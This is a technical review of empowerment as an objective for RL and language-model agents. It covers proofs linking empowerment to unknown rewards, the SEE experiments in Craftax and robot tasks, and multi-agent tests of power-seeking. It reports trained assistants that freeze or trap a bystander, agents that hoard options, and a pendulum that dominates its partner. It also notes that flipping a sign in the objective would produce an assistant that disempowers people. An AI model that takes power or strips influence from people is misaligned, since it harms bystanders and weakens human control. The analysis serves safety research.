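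| What the assistant can do | Trained to empower the user | Trained on the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one layout, an assistant that could only push boxes ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. In another, the bystander started out trapped in a corner, and the assistant left them there because freeing them would not have helped the user. The assistants had no reason to harm the bystander, but their reward did not include the bystander's empowerment.

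Under Yang and colleagues' definition, the percentages count any drop, however small. An assistant that affected bystanders only by accident might, in about half the layouts, leave them worse off than the random assistant would. The figures for empowerment therefore show that harm to bystanders is common, but not that it is the rule. The layouts also start with boxes around the user and a clear path for the bystander, so the bystander has more to lose.

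When the assistant could freeze the bystander, training it on the user's goal led to harm in nearly every layout, while training it to empower the user led to less harm than when it could not freeze the bystander. Yang and colleagues suggest that this is because their estimate of the user's empowerment already assumes that the bystander moves at random, so the assistant gains little by stopping them. If so, the reduction in harm depends on how they estimate empowerment.

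The obvious remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 110 further layouts, where people had to fetch a key before entering their goal. An assistant that served only the user had reduced the bystander's empowerment in 106 of them. With the joint objective, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of those 106 and did not change significantly in the rest. The bystander also earned more reward, but the user earned less. The sum weights both people equally, which is only one of many options, and Heitzig and Potham criticise the empowerment literature for not addressing how to combine the power of several people.

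Neither objective includes the assistant's own power, so an assistant could gain a great deal of power without affecting its score, as long as the people named in the formula kept their influence. Myers and colleagues point out a separate risk, that changing one sign would produce an assistant that minimises a person's empowerment, which somebody might use against political opponents.

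## Ji and colleagues' theorems on empowered states and unknown rewards

The bound in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* depends on an invalid step, but a sounder proof might still connect influence with success at goals not yet specified. Three of the paper's researchers, Myers, Levine and Eysenbach, tried again with Catherine Ji in *The Geometry of Empowerment*. Ji and colleagues replace the assistant with a single agent that waits in some state, learns its reward function there, and then acts on it. They prove that an empowered agent can expect to gain in this setting if the world has finitely many states and the reward is equally likely to favour any of them. They also prove that the connection can fail completely if either condition is missing.

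### The radius of what an agent can reach

Ji and colleagues use closed-loop empowerment, in which an agent chooses a skill (a complete policy) and an observer sees the agent's state at one random later moment, about 100 steps away on average when γ is 0.99. Each skill gives every state a probability of being the one observed, and together these probabilities are the skill's *occupancy*. At the fork with two villages, for example, one skill puts nearly all its occupancy on village A and another on village B.

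Imagine a forecaster who knows where the agent starts but not which skill it will use. The forecaster has to commit to one forecast *q*, a probability for each state. If the agent's skill has occupancy *p*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence *D*(*p*‖*q*) is the forecaster's penalty, in bits, for having used *q* instead of *p*. Theorem 4.1 says that

$$
\mathcal{E}(s_0) = \min_{q}\;\max_{p\,\in\,\mathcal{P}(s_0)} D(p\,\|\,q)
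$$

where $\mathcal{P}(s_0)$ is the set of all occupancies the agent can produce from $s_0$. Empowerment is the worst penalty that remains after the forecaster has chosen the best forecast. In geometrical terms, *q* is the centre of the smallest ball that contains every future within the agent's reach, and empowerment is the ball's radius.

At the fork, with γ near 1, a forecast of 90% for village A and 10% for village B has a loss of 0.15 bits if the agent goes to A and 3.32 bits if it goes to B. An even forecast has a loss of 1 bit either way. No other forecast has a lower worst-case loss, so the radius is 1 bit, which is also the logarithm of the number of villages. Unlike counting, the theorem also covers noisy worlds and worlds with infinitely many states.

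Information theorists have known this equality for decades. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, had already applied it to the skills an agent learns without reward. Ji and colleagues apply it separately to each possible starting state, which lets them compare states.

They illustrate the comparison with a five-by-five grid in which an agent can walk along a hallway but needs a key to enter the rest of the room. The key lies at the top of the hallway and the agent starts at the bottom. An empowerment maximiser fetches the key, walks to the middle square and stays there. The same square is worth less without the key, because being there without it is a different state with different futures. The agent can put the key back, so nothing it does is permanent. As γ approaches 1, the differences between states therefore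 shrink towards zero, just as all eleven cells of the robot's floor scored alike at five steps.

Ji and colleagues describe highly empowered states as central, but the centre in their theorem is the forecast *q*, not the state the agent is in. A state scores highly if the futures reachable from it differ widely, wherever it lies on a map, so an airport on the coast can score higher than a village in the middle of the country. Salge and colleagues had left open the question of when a state's empowerment over a few steps indicates how close it is, in ordinary distance, to everywhere else. Researchers had found worlds where the two are correlated and could construct worlds where they are not. Theorem 4.1 does not settle the question, since it concerns the divergence between futures rather than the number of steps between places.

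### Skills that cover some goals and miss others

The theorem also shows that the skills that transmit the most information all lie on the surface of the ball. Each is a corner of the set of occupancies, meaning that it is not a mixture of other occupancies. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that every corner is the best policy for some reward function, so an agent that learns skills purely to make them distinguishable ends up with skills that are each ideal for some goal.

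The converse fails, as an unreliable airline can show. It sells three tickets:

| Ticket | North coast | South coast | Islands | Divergence from the best forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0.45 bits |
| Southern | 10% | 80% | 10% | 0.45 bits |
| Roving | 35% | 35% | 30% | 0.22 bits |

The best forecast is 45% for each coast and 10% for the islands. The roving ticket falls inside the ball, so a traveller who wants to transmit as much information as possible never buys it. But a traveller who cares only about reaching the islands would triple their chance by buying it.

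Eysenbach and colleagues prove that such omissions are normal. Barring coincidences, the most informative set contains no more skills than the world has states, while the number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of states. A world with eleven states and five actions can have up to about 49 million corners, and the set includes at most eleven of them. Letting the agent learn more skills does not help, because the extra ones duplicate those it already has.

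They also prove a positive result about unknown rewards. Suppose an agent has a habitual occupancy, an adversary picks the reward function, and the agent may then change its occupancy, with a penalty equal to the divergence between the new occupancy and the old. Its loss is this penalty plus any reward it still forgoes. The habitual occupancy with the smallest worst-case loss is the average occupancy of the most informative skills, and that loss equals the information the skills transmit.

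That result supports adopting a habit, but not seeking a particular state. The worst-case loss is 1 bit at the fork and zero in a dead end, where an agent never has to change anything. A more empowered state offers more to gain, but its worst-case loss is also larger. The result also assumes that an agent can move straight from one occupancy to another, without having to learn which actions produce it. Eysenbach and colleagues call this model of learning idealised and "somewhat unrealistic".

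### Doorways and repeated attempts

Lemma 4.2 expresses empowerment as time saved. An agent starts from $s_0$, follows a skill until a random moment, and notes where it is. It then returns to $s_0$ for another attempt. Let $N(s_+)$ be the average number of attempts it needs to finish in state $s_+$ if it picks a new skill at random each time, and $N(s_+\mid z)$ the average number if it always uses skill *z*. Then

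$$
\mathcal{E}(s_0) = \max\;\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{N(s_+)}{N(s_+\mid z)}\right]
$$

where the maximum is over sets of skills and the average is over skills and the states they lead to. From the hall with nine exits, an agent that picks among its ten options at random needs ten attempts on average to finish in a particular place. An agent that sticks to the right option needs one. The saving is a factor of ten, or 3.32 bits.

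The proof takes one line. If an attempt succeeds with probability *p*, an agent needs 1/*p* attempts on average, so the ratio of attempts equals the probability ratio in the definition of mutual information.

Ji and colleagues title the lemma "Bottleneck states are high potential empowerment states", which overstates the result, because the formula holds for every state in a finite world. Whether an opening between two areas scores highly depends on the layout and the discount rate, γ. They tested this in eight-by-eight grids with a wall across them. When the opening was in the middle of the wall, it had high empowerment at a γ of both 0.5 and 0.95. When it was in a corner, the centres of the two halves scored highest at 0.5, and the opening scored highest only at 0.95. An agent that looks only a step or two ahead gains little from an opening in the corner, because walls block most of its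 moves there.

The lemma counts fresh attempts from the same starting point, not steps on one continuous journey. For continuous journeys, Ji and colleagues define a related quantity in which the agent picks each new skill where the last one stopped. The information carried by the agent's first choice then equals the average reduction in a measure of travel time to later states. This quantity also peaks at the openings in their grids, but it differs from the empowerment in their other theorems.

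### A guaranteed gain from unknown rewards

These results describe empowerment without mentioning goals. Theorem 4.3 brings goals in. Suppose the world has *N* states, and the agent has prepared a set of skills for use from $s_0$. Someone then draws a reward for each state, independently, from a bell curve with mean zero and variance *N*. The agent sees all the rewards and uses whichever skill has the highest expected reward. Its average result is

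$$
J(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_r\left[\max_z \sum_s p(s\mid s_0,z)\,r(s)\right]
$$

An agent that ignored the rewards would average zero, so *J* is what the agent gains by being able to respond to them. The theorem says that

$$
J(s_0)\;\ge\;\frac{I(Z;S_+\mid s_0)}{c\sqrt{2\pi}}\;\approx\;\frac{I(Z;S_+\mid s_0)}{2.02}
$$

where *I* is the information the skills transmit, in nats, and *c* is about 0.80. If the skills are the most informative ones available, *I* is the state's empowerment.

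If an agent can go to either of two rooms and must then stay there, and γ is near 1, its choice transmits ln 2 nats, or about 0.69, so the theorem guarantees an average reward of about 0.34. The true average is about 0.80, because the agent gets the larger of two random numbers with variance 2.

The proof first shows that distinct skills are valuable. For a skill *z*, let $p_z$ be its occupancy and $\bar p$ the average occupancy of all the skills, and define

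$$
d_z = \sqrt{N\sum_s \big(p_z(s)-\bar p(s)\big)^2}
$$

The best skill does at least as well as the better of *z* and a skill picked at random. Since both average zero, the better of the two averages half the average size of the gap between them. With normally distributed rewards, that gap has standard deviation $d_z$, and half its average size is $d_z/\sqrt{2\pi}$, so *J* is at least this large for every skill *z*.

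It remains to show that skills cannot transmit much information without being distinct in this sense. Standard inequalities give

$$
I \;\le\; c\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_z\big[d_z^2\big]}
$$

and combining the two results gives the theorem. In the two-room case, $d_z$ is 1 for both skills. The first step then guarantees 0.40, and the second lowers this to 0.34.

Every step of the proof is valid, and unlike the earlier theorem about assistants, it still holds when choices are permanent. Under its assumptions, high empowerment also guarantees a minimum level of POWER, Turner's measure. An optimal policy does at least as well as the best skill the agent prepared, so POWER calculated with this reward prior is at least *J*.

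How much it guarantees is another matter. Ji and colleagues found in small test worlds that the guarantee comes closer to the true value when the agent has more reliable control, and falls further below it as the number of options grows. With perfect control over a choice of permanent rooms, the figures are:

| Rooms | Guaranteed *J* | Actual *J* | Guarantee, in standard deviations of one room's reward | Actual value, in the same units |
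|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.14 | 4.87 | 0.36 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.28 | 25.1 | 0.23 | 2.51 |

The last two columns matter because the variance of each reward grows with the number of states, *N*. The guarantee never exceeds 0.37 standard deviations of a single state's reward, since empowerment is at most ln *N* while the standard deviation is √*N*. In a world with a million states, it is at most 0.007 standard deviations. An agent with perfect control does far better than the theorem guarantees.

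Ji and colleagues make the variance grow so that splitting every state in two leaves the distribution of each skill's reward unchanged, provided each skill divides its time equally between the halves. This partly answers the worry about near-duplicates in Heitzig and Potham's list of goals. But it works only if no skill can favour one half over the other. If the agent can choose between two versions of living by the sea, the prior gives them independent rewards, however alike they are.

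### When the less empowered state is better

Even if a lower limit rises with empowerment, the more empowered of two states may not be the better place to wait. Suppose a world has three final rooms, whose rewards are drawn independently from the same bell curve. From one waiting room, an agent can always reach whichever of rooms 1 and 2 it chooses, but it cannot reach room 3. From another, it can aim at any of the three, reaching its target with probability 0.8 and each of the others with probability 0.1.

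| | Two exact choices | Three imperfect choices |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 1 bit | 0.66 bits |
| Average reward of the best choice, in standard deviations | 0.56 | 0.59 |

An empowerment maximiser waits where it has two exact choices, but an agent that expects to learn its goal does better with three imperfect ones. With two exact choices, the agent gets the larger of two random rewards, which averages 0.56. With three imperfect choices, each gives a tenth of every room's reward plus a further 0.7 of the target room's reward. The largest of three random rewards averages 0.85, so the agent gets 0.7 times 0.85 on average, or about 0.59.

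Expected reward is linear in probability, so it falls only slightly when the agent hits the target slightly less often. Information falls faster, because even occasional misses make it hard for an observer to tell what the agent was aiming at. The two measures therefore rank the exact and imperfect choices differently when the hit rate is between about 78% and 89%. Below that range, the exact choices are better on both measures, and above it the imperfect ones are.

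Ji and colleagues make the same point with a hit rate of 23 in 30 (about 77%), but their example needs a correction. They treat each case as a separate world, so the rewards have variance 3 with three rooms and variance 2 with two. If the variances are equal, the three choices earn 0.55, slightly less than the two exact choices, and the order does not flip. A slightly higher hit rate fixes the example, so their conclusion stands.

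They describe the disagreement as one between two geometries. Information depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between occupancies. The value of adapting depends on the Gaussian width of the set of occupancies, which is roughly how far the set extends in a given direction, averaged over random directions. Each direction is a reward function, and the set extends far in that direction if some skill does much better than average on that reward. A set with a large Gaussian width often has a large information radius too, but it need not.

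### Many options in a very small space

The gap can grow without limit when states lie in continuous space. Suppose an agent can take one step to any of *K* places and must then stay there. Its empowerment is γ log₂ *K* bits, which grows without limit as *K* increases. In Proposition G.2, all *K* places lie inside a ball of radius ε. For any goal whose reward changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, the expected rewards of any two skills then differ by at most 2γε.

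For example, a robot might have to go through one of two doors, with γ at 0.99. The left door gives it a choice of two places to settle, ten metres apart. The right door gives it a million places to settle, all within a millimetre of a mark on the floor. If reward can change by at most 1 per metre, the choice behind the left door can make a difference of up to 9.9, and the one behind the right door at most 0.002. But the robot has 0.99 bits of empowerment behind the left door and 19.7 bits behind the right. If the places behind the right door formed a continuous range, its empowerment there would be infinite.

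Theorem 4.3 still holds for the million places, since there are finitely many of them. There is no contradiction because the theorem assumes that each place's reward is drawn independently, so moving a thousandth of a millimetre can turn a wonderful outcome into a terrible one. Gallow's readers objected to the same assumption on the grounds that agents usually value similar worlds similarly.

Salge and colleagues noticed a mild form of the problem in 2013. They wrote that, without noise, two action sequences that end in neighbouring places count for as much as two that end far apart. A little noise helps because it blurs neighbouring endpoints together. If the robot's position were uncertain by a centimetre, an observer could hardly tell the million places apart, and the right door would lose nearly all its appeal. But the score then depends on how precise the robot's motors and sensors are,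 so a better sensor would make the millimetre of floor attractive again even though it would be no more useful.

The problem also occurs in practice. Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, observed that robots trained to make their skills distinguishable often learn simple, static behaviours and explore little, because a small difference identifies a skill as well as a large one does. They replaced mutual information with a measure that also rewards distance between states, defined as the fewest steps from one to the other. Their method was the first of its kind to learn varied ways of moving from images for both a simulated four-legged robot and a simulated humanoid.

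Counting steps would not separate the robot's two doors, though, because every place behind either door is one step away, whether its neighbour is a micrometre or a kilometre off. The distance that matters for adaptation depends on the goal. For some goals it is distance in metres, but for others it might be the difference in temperature or in the number of people nearby.

### Control over things nobody cares about

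Theorem 4.3 also requires the prior to treat all states alike, a condition that Proposition H.1 relaxes. Ji and colleagues let rewards vary more in some respects than in others, and define λ as the smallest variance, after rescaling, that the prior gives to any combination of states' rewards. The guaranteed gain is then the old one multiplied by √λ. If no goal ever depends on some feature of the world, such as the colour of a door, λ is zero and the guarantee falls to zero in every state, even those where the agent controls things that do matter and its actual gain may be large.

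Proposition H.2 shows that the gain from learning the reward can itself be zero. For any number of rooms *K*, Ji and colleagues construct a world in which this happens even though the agent has γ log₂ *K* bits of empowerment. The agent fully controls which room it ends up in, but every goal that the prior allows values all *K* rooms equally, so it has no reason to prefer one.

An agent that is indifferent to everything within reach is an extreme case. Ordinarily, an agent cares more about some choices than others, as a tenant might when choosing between two flats. In the first flat, the tenant can choose among eight wall colours but cannot adjust the heating. In the second, the tenant can turn the heating on or off but cannot change the wall colour. Empowerment is 3 bits in the first flat and 1 bit in the second. Suppose the values of different temperatures vary with a standard deviation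 of 1 and the values of different colours with a standard deviation of 0.01. Being able to choose is worth 0.014 on average in the first flat and 0.56 in the second, about forty times as much. If the prior instead gave both a standard deviation of 1, the first flat would be better, at 1.42 to 0.56.

*Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) contains a related example. An agent can either set a variable that has no effect on its task, which gives it *m* bits of empowerment, or inspect a hidden fact that is useful to know. Setting the variable raises its empowerment but teaches it nothing about the fact. The proposed remedy is a "relevance gate", which gives no credit for control over variables that do not affect the value of the task. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues restrict the variables by hand for a similar reason. In one experiment with a simulated four-legged robot and a ball,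 they count only the ball's position. Either remedy would favour the flat with the heating, but only if someone already knew that tenants care more about warmth than about paint.

### What remains of the proxy claim

Ji and colleagues call their theorems a "partial answer" to Salge and colleagues' hypothesis that empowerment helps with a range of goals, and conclude that the hypothesis is not generally true of empowerment as researchers now define it. That conclusion seems right. When the world has finitely many states and the prior treats them alike, an agent in an empowered state is sure to gain something, on average, from learning its goal. This supports the proxy claim better than any earlier theorem did. But it does not show that the most empowered state is the best place to wait, and it gives no useful information about goals that depend on only a few features of the world, as most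 human goals probably do.

As in the hall with nine exits, the gain depends on the agent moving on once it knows its reward. The theorem also covers only what happens from $s_0$ onward, so it leaves out what the agent gave up to get there.

Other researchers have concluded that the measure should fit the tasks. *Task Adaptation from Skills* (2024), a follow-up to Eysenbach and colleagues' research, argues that adaptation requires skills to be diverse and clearly separated from one another, and that maximising mutual information guarantees neither. *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization* (2026) reports that each way of scoring how well an agent reaches its goals has a matching measure of diversity, for which more diverse skills allow the agent's behaviour to respond more strongly to the goal. A designer who knows which kind of task is coming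 can therefore choose a suitable measure. The measure needs no particular reward function, but choosing it requires some knowledge of the goals, so it is only partly independent of them.

None of these theorems bears on the convergence claim. The agents in them have no goal until they are in the empowered state, so the results cannot show that an agent with a goal would go there. Once the agents learn their goals, they use different skills, and according to Theorem 4.1 the most informative skills lie as far as possible from their common centre. In the hall, nine of the ten such skills lead out of it.

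## What agents trained only to maximise empowerment do

Ji and colleagues' theorems concern the value of an empowered state to an agent that later learns a goal. They don't settle whether an agent with no goal, rewarded only for empowerment, seeks power in any sense that would worry people, so experiments are needed to find out.

For most of the measure's history, researchers could run such agents only in small worlds. Klyubin and colleagues began in 2005 with grids and mazes, and in *Keep Your Options Open* (2008) they suggested that the measure could indicate the direction in which organisms' senses and limbs evolve. In *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, Jung, Polani and Stone (2012) got a simulated pendulum to swing itself upright, a bicycle to stay up and an acrobat to hold a handstand. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge,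 Glackin and Polani, 2014) put an agent in a world of blocks, where it bridged a stream of lava and retreated to islands, caves or the dry side of a dam when lava spread over the ground. The agent survived every one of about 50 runs. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* used neural networks to produce similar behaviour from images, with a horizon of five steps. In *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020) balanced a pole on a cart about as quickly as with a reward for the pole's angle.

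### Measuring with one policy, travelling with another

*Scaling Empowered Agents* (October 2026) uses much larger worlds. Ji and colleagues' method, Skills Estimate Empowerment (SEE), trains two policies together. A *skill policy* shows how many distinguishable futures a state offers, and a *travel policy* learns to reach the states that offer the most.

The skill policy takes a random code as an extra input and acts on it for the rest of the episode. A classifier estimates the probability of each code from the state where the skill began and a randomly chosen later state. The higher the probability it gives the right code, the more reward the skill policy receives. With eight possible codes, a probability of 100% would earn 3 bits (log₂ 8), 50% would earn 2 bits, and one in eight, which is chance level, would earn nothing. SEE draws its codes from a continuous range, but the principle is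 the same. The average reward over codes is a lower bound on the state's empowerment, by the argument about an observer who guesses the agent's actions.

The travel policy's only reward is this estimate, so it is the policy that maximises empowerment. It acts for the first 100 steps of each episode. The skill policy then acts with a random code, for 300 steps in the robot tasks and up to 900 in the game.

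The handover matters because skills practised only at the starting point are a poor guide to what the agent could do elsewhere. When Ji and colleagues trained the two policies in separate episodes, the travel policy no longer reliably reached the places where empowerment was highest in two of the three robot tasks.

The reward formula includes a normalising term that discourages exploration, so Ji and colleagues leave it out for the first 30% of training and phase it in over the next 50%. The skills' scores estimate a lower bound on empowerment only when the term is at full strength.

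### Wood, tools and shelter

The largest test was Craftax-Classic, a fast version of the survival game Crafter, which resembles a two-dimensional Minecraft. The agent sees only its surroundings and can choose from 17 actions. The game has 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or making a pickaxe, but SEE gets no reward for them.

After a billion steps of training, SEE unlocked seven or eight of the 22 in a typical episode. The best earlier method without task rewards, from *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (Mohamed, Ji and colleagues, 2026), unlocked about 5.5. It rewards an agent for reaching situations whose futures are hard to predict.

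The comparison makes SEE look somewhat better than it is. The billion steps exclude the extra 0.9 steps SEE took in copies of the game for each step of play. The score also covers the whole episode, while the travel policy controls only the first 100 steps. In one episode that Ji and colleagues illustrate, the travel policy collected wood, built a crafting table and made a wooden sword. From that point, different skills led the agent to sleep, plant a sapling, collect stone, make a pickaxe, build a furnace and defeat an enemy.

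A higher score also does not mean more empowerment-seeking. Agents trained without the normalising term unlocked more than nine achievements, although their reward no longer estimated a bound on empowerment. Agents trained with the term at full strength from the start unlocked far fewer. The term was otherwise at 40% of full strength at one billion steps. Seven or eight achievements is also a modest total for the game. *Craftax* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) found that ordinary learning agents given the game's own reward quickly mastered most of the basic achievements in the harder full version.

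Still, gathering and tool-making are what one would expect from an agent that counts possible inventories. Suppose a player stands within reach of a crafting table, some stone and some coal. One piece of wood makes a pickaxe or a sword, the player can have one of each, and mining requires the pickaxe. Making a tool or mining one item takes one step, and the player may also do nothing. Over five steps, the possibilities are:

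| The player has | Inventories within reach | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 bits |
| Two pieces of wood | 27 | 4.75 bits |
| A sword and one piece of wood | 16 | 4.00 bits |
| A pickaxe and one piece of wood | 36 | 5.17 bits |
| A pickaxe and a sword | 21 | 4.39 bits |

An empowerment maximiser would collect the wood and make the pickaxe, because having the pickaxe makes more inventories reachable than keeping the wood used to make it. It would then keep the last piece of wood forever. In the real game, a sword also helps against enemies, which may be why the travel policy made one.

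An agent scored on its inventory should fill it almost by definition, so the agents' survival is more informative. They learned to dodge and kill zombies and skeletons, even though the score leaves out health, hunger and thirst. This is a small but clear case of instrumental behaviour, because a dead agent cannot change its inventory.

Ji and colleagues also trained an agent whose only reward was 1 for every step it stayed alive. It learned to survive but not to make anything complicated. Salge and colleagues had expected a similar contrast in their world of blocks. They wrote that a penalty for touching lava would teach an agent to avoid lava but give it no reason to go on to dig a larger cave.

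The most striking behaviour is house-building. Early in training, an agent surrounded itself with plants and crafting tables, which Ji and colleagues describe as a defence against the enemies that appear at night. Another possible explanation is that the agent was using up items to make its skill recognisable to the classifier, whose only input is the inventory. Planting uses up saplings and building tables uses up wood, so such a skill could leave a ring of objects around the agent whether or not there were enemies. To separate the two explanations, one could check whether agents build more when enemies are near and whether those that build live longer.

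The evidence for the various behaviours is uneven. A *seed* is a separate training run with its own random starting conditions.

| Observation | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Seven or eight achievements | 5 seeds, each tested in 128 random worlds |
| Gathering materials and making tools | An example from 1 seed |
| A house | An example from 1 seed; selected episodes from the other 4 show placed objects |
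| Dodging and killing enemies | An example from 1 seed |

The examples show that SEE can produce these behaviours but not how often it does.

### The variables do the work of a goal

For the robot tasks, Ji and colleagues used a simulated four-legged "ant" in a closed arena with a ball, and a gripper with three cubes in the corner of a play area. They trained five seeds for each task, with 500 million steps for the ant and 100 million for the gripper.

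| Task | What the empowerment score counts | Where the travel policy goes | What the skills do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, full state | 42 variables, including its joints, its position and the ball's | The centre of the arena | Spread out in different directions |
| Ant, ball only | The ball's two coordinates | The ball | Kick and dribble it in different directions |
| Gripper | The cubes' nine coordinates | Behind the cubes | Knock them in different directions |

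The ant has the same body and arena in both tasks, but it keeps away from the walls and ignores the ball when the score counts everything, and plays with the ball when the score counts only the ball's two coordinates. Someone who wanted a robot to fetch balls could start it off by choosing those coordinates, without writing a reward function for fetching.

The contrast between the ant's destinations is weaker evidence than it seems, because the ball starts at the centre of the arena in the ball-only task, so an ant that was merely heading for the centre would also end up near the ball. The ant's skills are better evidence, since it dribbles the ball only in that task. Starting the ball near a wall would test the travel policy more cleanly.

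Older methods did worse on all three tasks. Ji and colleagues reimplemented the 2015 method and Zhao and colleagues' method because complete code was not available for either. With both methods, the ant barely moved when the score counted its full state. Zhao and colleagues' method sometimes got the ant to the ball, but the ant then kicked the ball into a corner, where there are fewer places to send it next.

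Besides choosing variables, Ji and colleagues had to change the objective and restrict the classifier to get the ant to the centre. When they followed the definition of empowerment strictly, always comparing later states with the one where the skill began, the classifier for all 42 variables learned to recognise skills from tiny movements, and the ant hardly went anywhere. Their main version for the robots uses a slightly different quantity, which also draws on states from the middle of a skill. They also add random noise to the classifier's input, so that very small movements don't help it recognise skills, and limit the patterns it can learn.

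Without that last limit, the ant's estimated empowerment was higher but its behaviour was worse. In the ball-only task, the ball visited 280 of the arena's 576 squares during training, compared with 539 in the standard version. The earlier problem of a million places within a millimetre had appeared in a trained robot. Ji and colleagues judged choices like this limit partly by whether the ant reached the centre or the ball, so their idea of sensible behaviour helped shape the method.

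Choosing the horizon takes similar judgement. For each task, Jung and colleagues used trial and error to find the shortest horizon that would "achieve the desired effect". They also point out that in all their tasks the agent has to avoid states it cannot recover from, such as a fallen bicycle. Empowerment suits such tasks well. An agent maximising empowerment learned to balance the pendulum within 3 training episodes, whereas a standard algorithm that was given the goal needed between 23 and 165, though the standard algorithm balanced it somewhat better in the end. But Jung and colleagues concede that empowerment would not help if someone wanted the pendulum to rest at an angle.

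In the world of blocks, the horizon was 15 steps, and the agent paid little attention to the spreading lava until it came close. SEE looks about 100 steps ahead on average in the robot tasks but only about 20 in Crafter, where an episode can last 1,000. The gathering and tool-making therefore come from a fairly short-sighted agent, and are little evidence of how the very patient agents Cannell had in mind would behave.

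Flocks also show how much the variables matter. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) simulated 125 agents that tend to turn the way their neighbours are heading. That tendency alone leads them all to move in the same direction. When each agent maximised its empowerment over its own heading, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions. In an earlier model, agents that tried to keep many different *views* within reach stayed together and aligned their headings. Shah and colleagues attribute part of this contrast to what the agents sense, though the two models also differ in other ways.

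So although empowerment needs no reward function, whoever chooses the variables and the horizon gives the agent something quite like a goal, and a different choice would give it a different goal.

### Accruing options and spending them

Ji and colleagues describe the travel policy as accruing empowerment and the skills as spending it. In the episodes they plot, the estimate rises while the ant walks to the centre or the gripper approaches the cubes, and it falls once a skill begins. (The plots use one seed and four skills per task.)

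The travel policy never uses the influence it gains. In the robot tasks, it moves to a good position and stays there until its time is up and the skill policy takes over. Belikov warns that an agent may settle in a small area with many states within easy reach, and proposes testing whether a limited supply of energy would force it to move on. A gripper that stops behind three cubes has a lot of influence over them, but it is not trying to acquire anything else.

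Salge and colleagues observed a purer case in an agent that could dig but not climb. The agent had a high score on the surface because the score counted every place it could reach by digging. It usually stood still there instead of digging, since it could not have come back up. This is the hoarding of options that Cannell's critics predicted, though in an agent with only a few dozen blocks.

The skills do use the agent's empowerment, but not to reach any particular goal. SEE picks the code at random, and a skill's reward depends only on how recognisable its results are. A test of the proxy claim would give the agent a task at the handover and compare its progress with that of an agent starting from scratch. Ji and colleagues measured achievements and distances instead. Their results fit the idea that empowered states are good starting points for many tasks, but they don't show how much time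 an agent would save by going to one first.

### Nobody else in the arena

None of SEE's worlds contains a person. Crafter has zombies and skeletons, but they are hazards, and an agent that kills them is protecting itself. The agents gather resources and take up space that nobody else needs, so the experiments cannot show whether an empowerment maximiser would take power from others.

Salge and colleagues mention earlier research in which an unpredictable neighbour lowered an agent's empowerment, because the neighbour's actions made the results of the agent's own actions less certain. The agent could respond by keeping its distance or by restraining the neighbour.

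Shah and colleagues tested agents that could not keep their distance by joining the tips of two pendulums with an elastic tendon. Each pendulum had its own motor and maximised its empowerment over its own angle, treating the other's movements as noise. A pendulum with a much stronger motor tended to swing upright and stay there, while the tendon held the weaker one back. When the motors were similar in strength, both pendulums could stand up together, but each generally had less empowerment than a pendulum that dominated its partner.

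The strong pendulum's objective did not include its neighbour's angle, so its dominance was a side effect. This resembles, on a small scale, what people fear from a machine that is indifferent to them. But it is weak evidence about empowerment in particular, because a strong pendulum rewarded only for standing upright would probably pull on the tendon just as hard.

Behaviour changed greatly when agents maximised another agent's empowerment instead of their own. When the right-hand pendulum maximised the left one's empowerment, the left one stood up with motors that were too weak to lift it when each pendulum maximised its own. In the flock, when 99 agents maximised the empowerment of a single leader, the leader's empowerment rose and it flew against the rest, while the others lined up with one another and lost their own freedom of direction.

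## Whether language-model agents given tasks gain empowerment

Agents rewarded only for empowerment gather materials and guard their options, but the convergence claim is about agents with ordinary goals. The most capable such agents are language-model agents. They receive a task in words and then act on their own for many steps, for example by clicking through a website or typing commands. If the claim is right, they should gain empowerment whatever their task.

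### Estimating influence from text

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) introduced the first empowerment estimator for agents that read and write text. It measures effective empowerment, the information that an agent's actual behaviour transmits to its future states. A neural network converts each description of a situation into a list of numbers, so that "agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" get similar lists. The estimator then compares predictions of the future made with and without information about the agent's current action, as Myers and colleagues' robot did.

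Song and colleagues checked the estimator in two games where they could also compute empowerment directly: a five-by-five grid with boxes, and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods. The rank correlation between the estimates and the direct values was 0.80 to 0.94, where 1 means both put the states in the same order. Estimated empowerment was higher where the agent could move the boxes that enclosed it, and where the disks were spread over several rods.

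The agents' design made a large difference to their effective empowerment. When Song and colleagues removed the instruction to reason before each move, effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. Letting an agent see its last three responses, instead of none, raised it from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. Larger Qwen2.5 models had more effective empowerment than smaller ones, but size made no clear difference for Gemma 3 or Llama 3.2. Across these variations, agents with more effective empowerment also tended to earn more reward.

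The results were less consistent on WebArena, a set of realistic websites for testing agents. Song and colleagues ran four models on a code-hosting site, a copy of Reddit, a shop and the shop's administration pages. On three of the sites, effective empowerment and reward had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.94. In the shop the two were unrelated, perhaps because the tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on navigating the site. Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was only 0.39, and chance alone would produce one at least that strong about one time in seven. Even so, the best of five simpler measures, such as the variety of pages visited, reached only 0.16.

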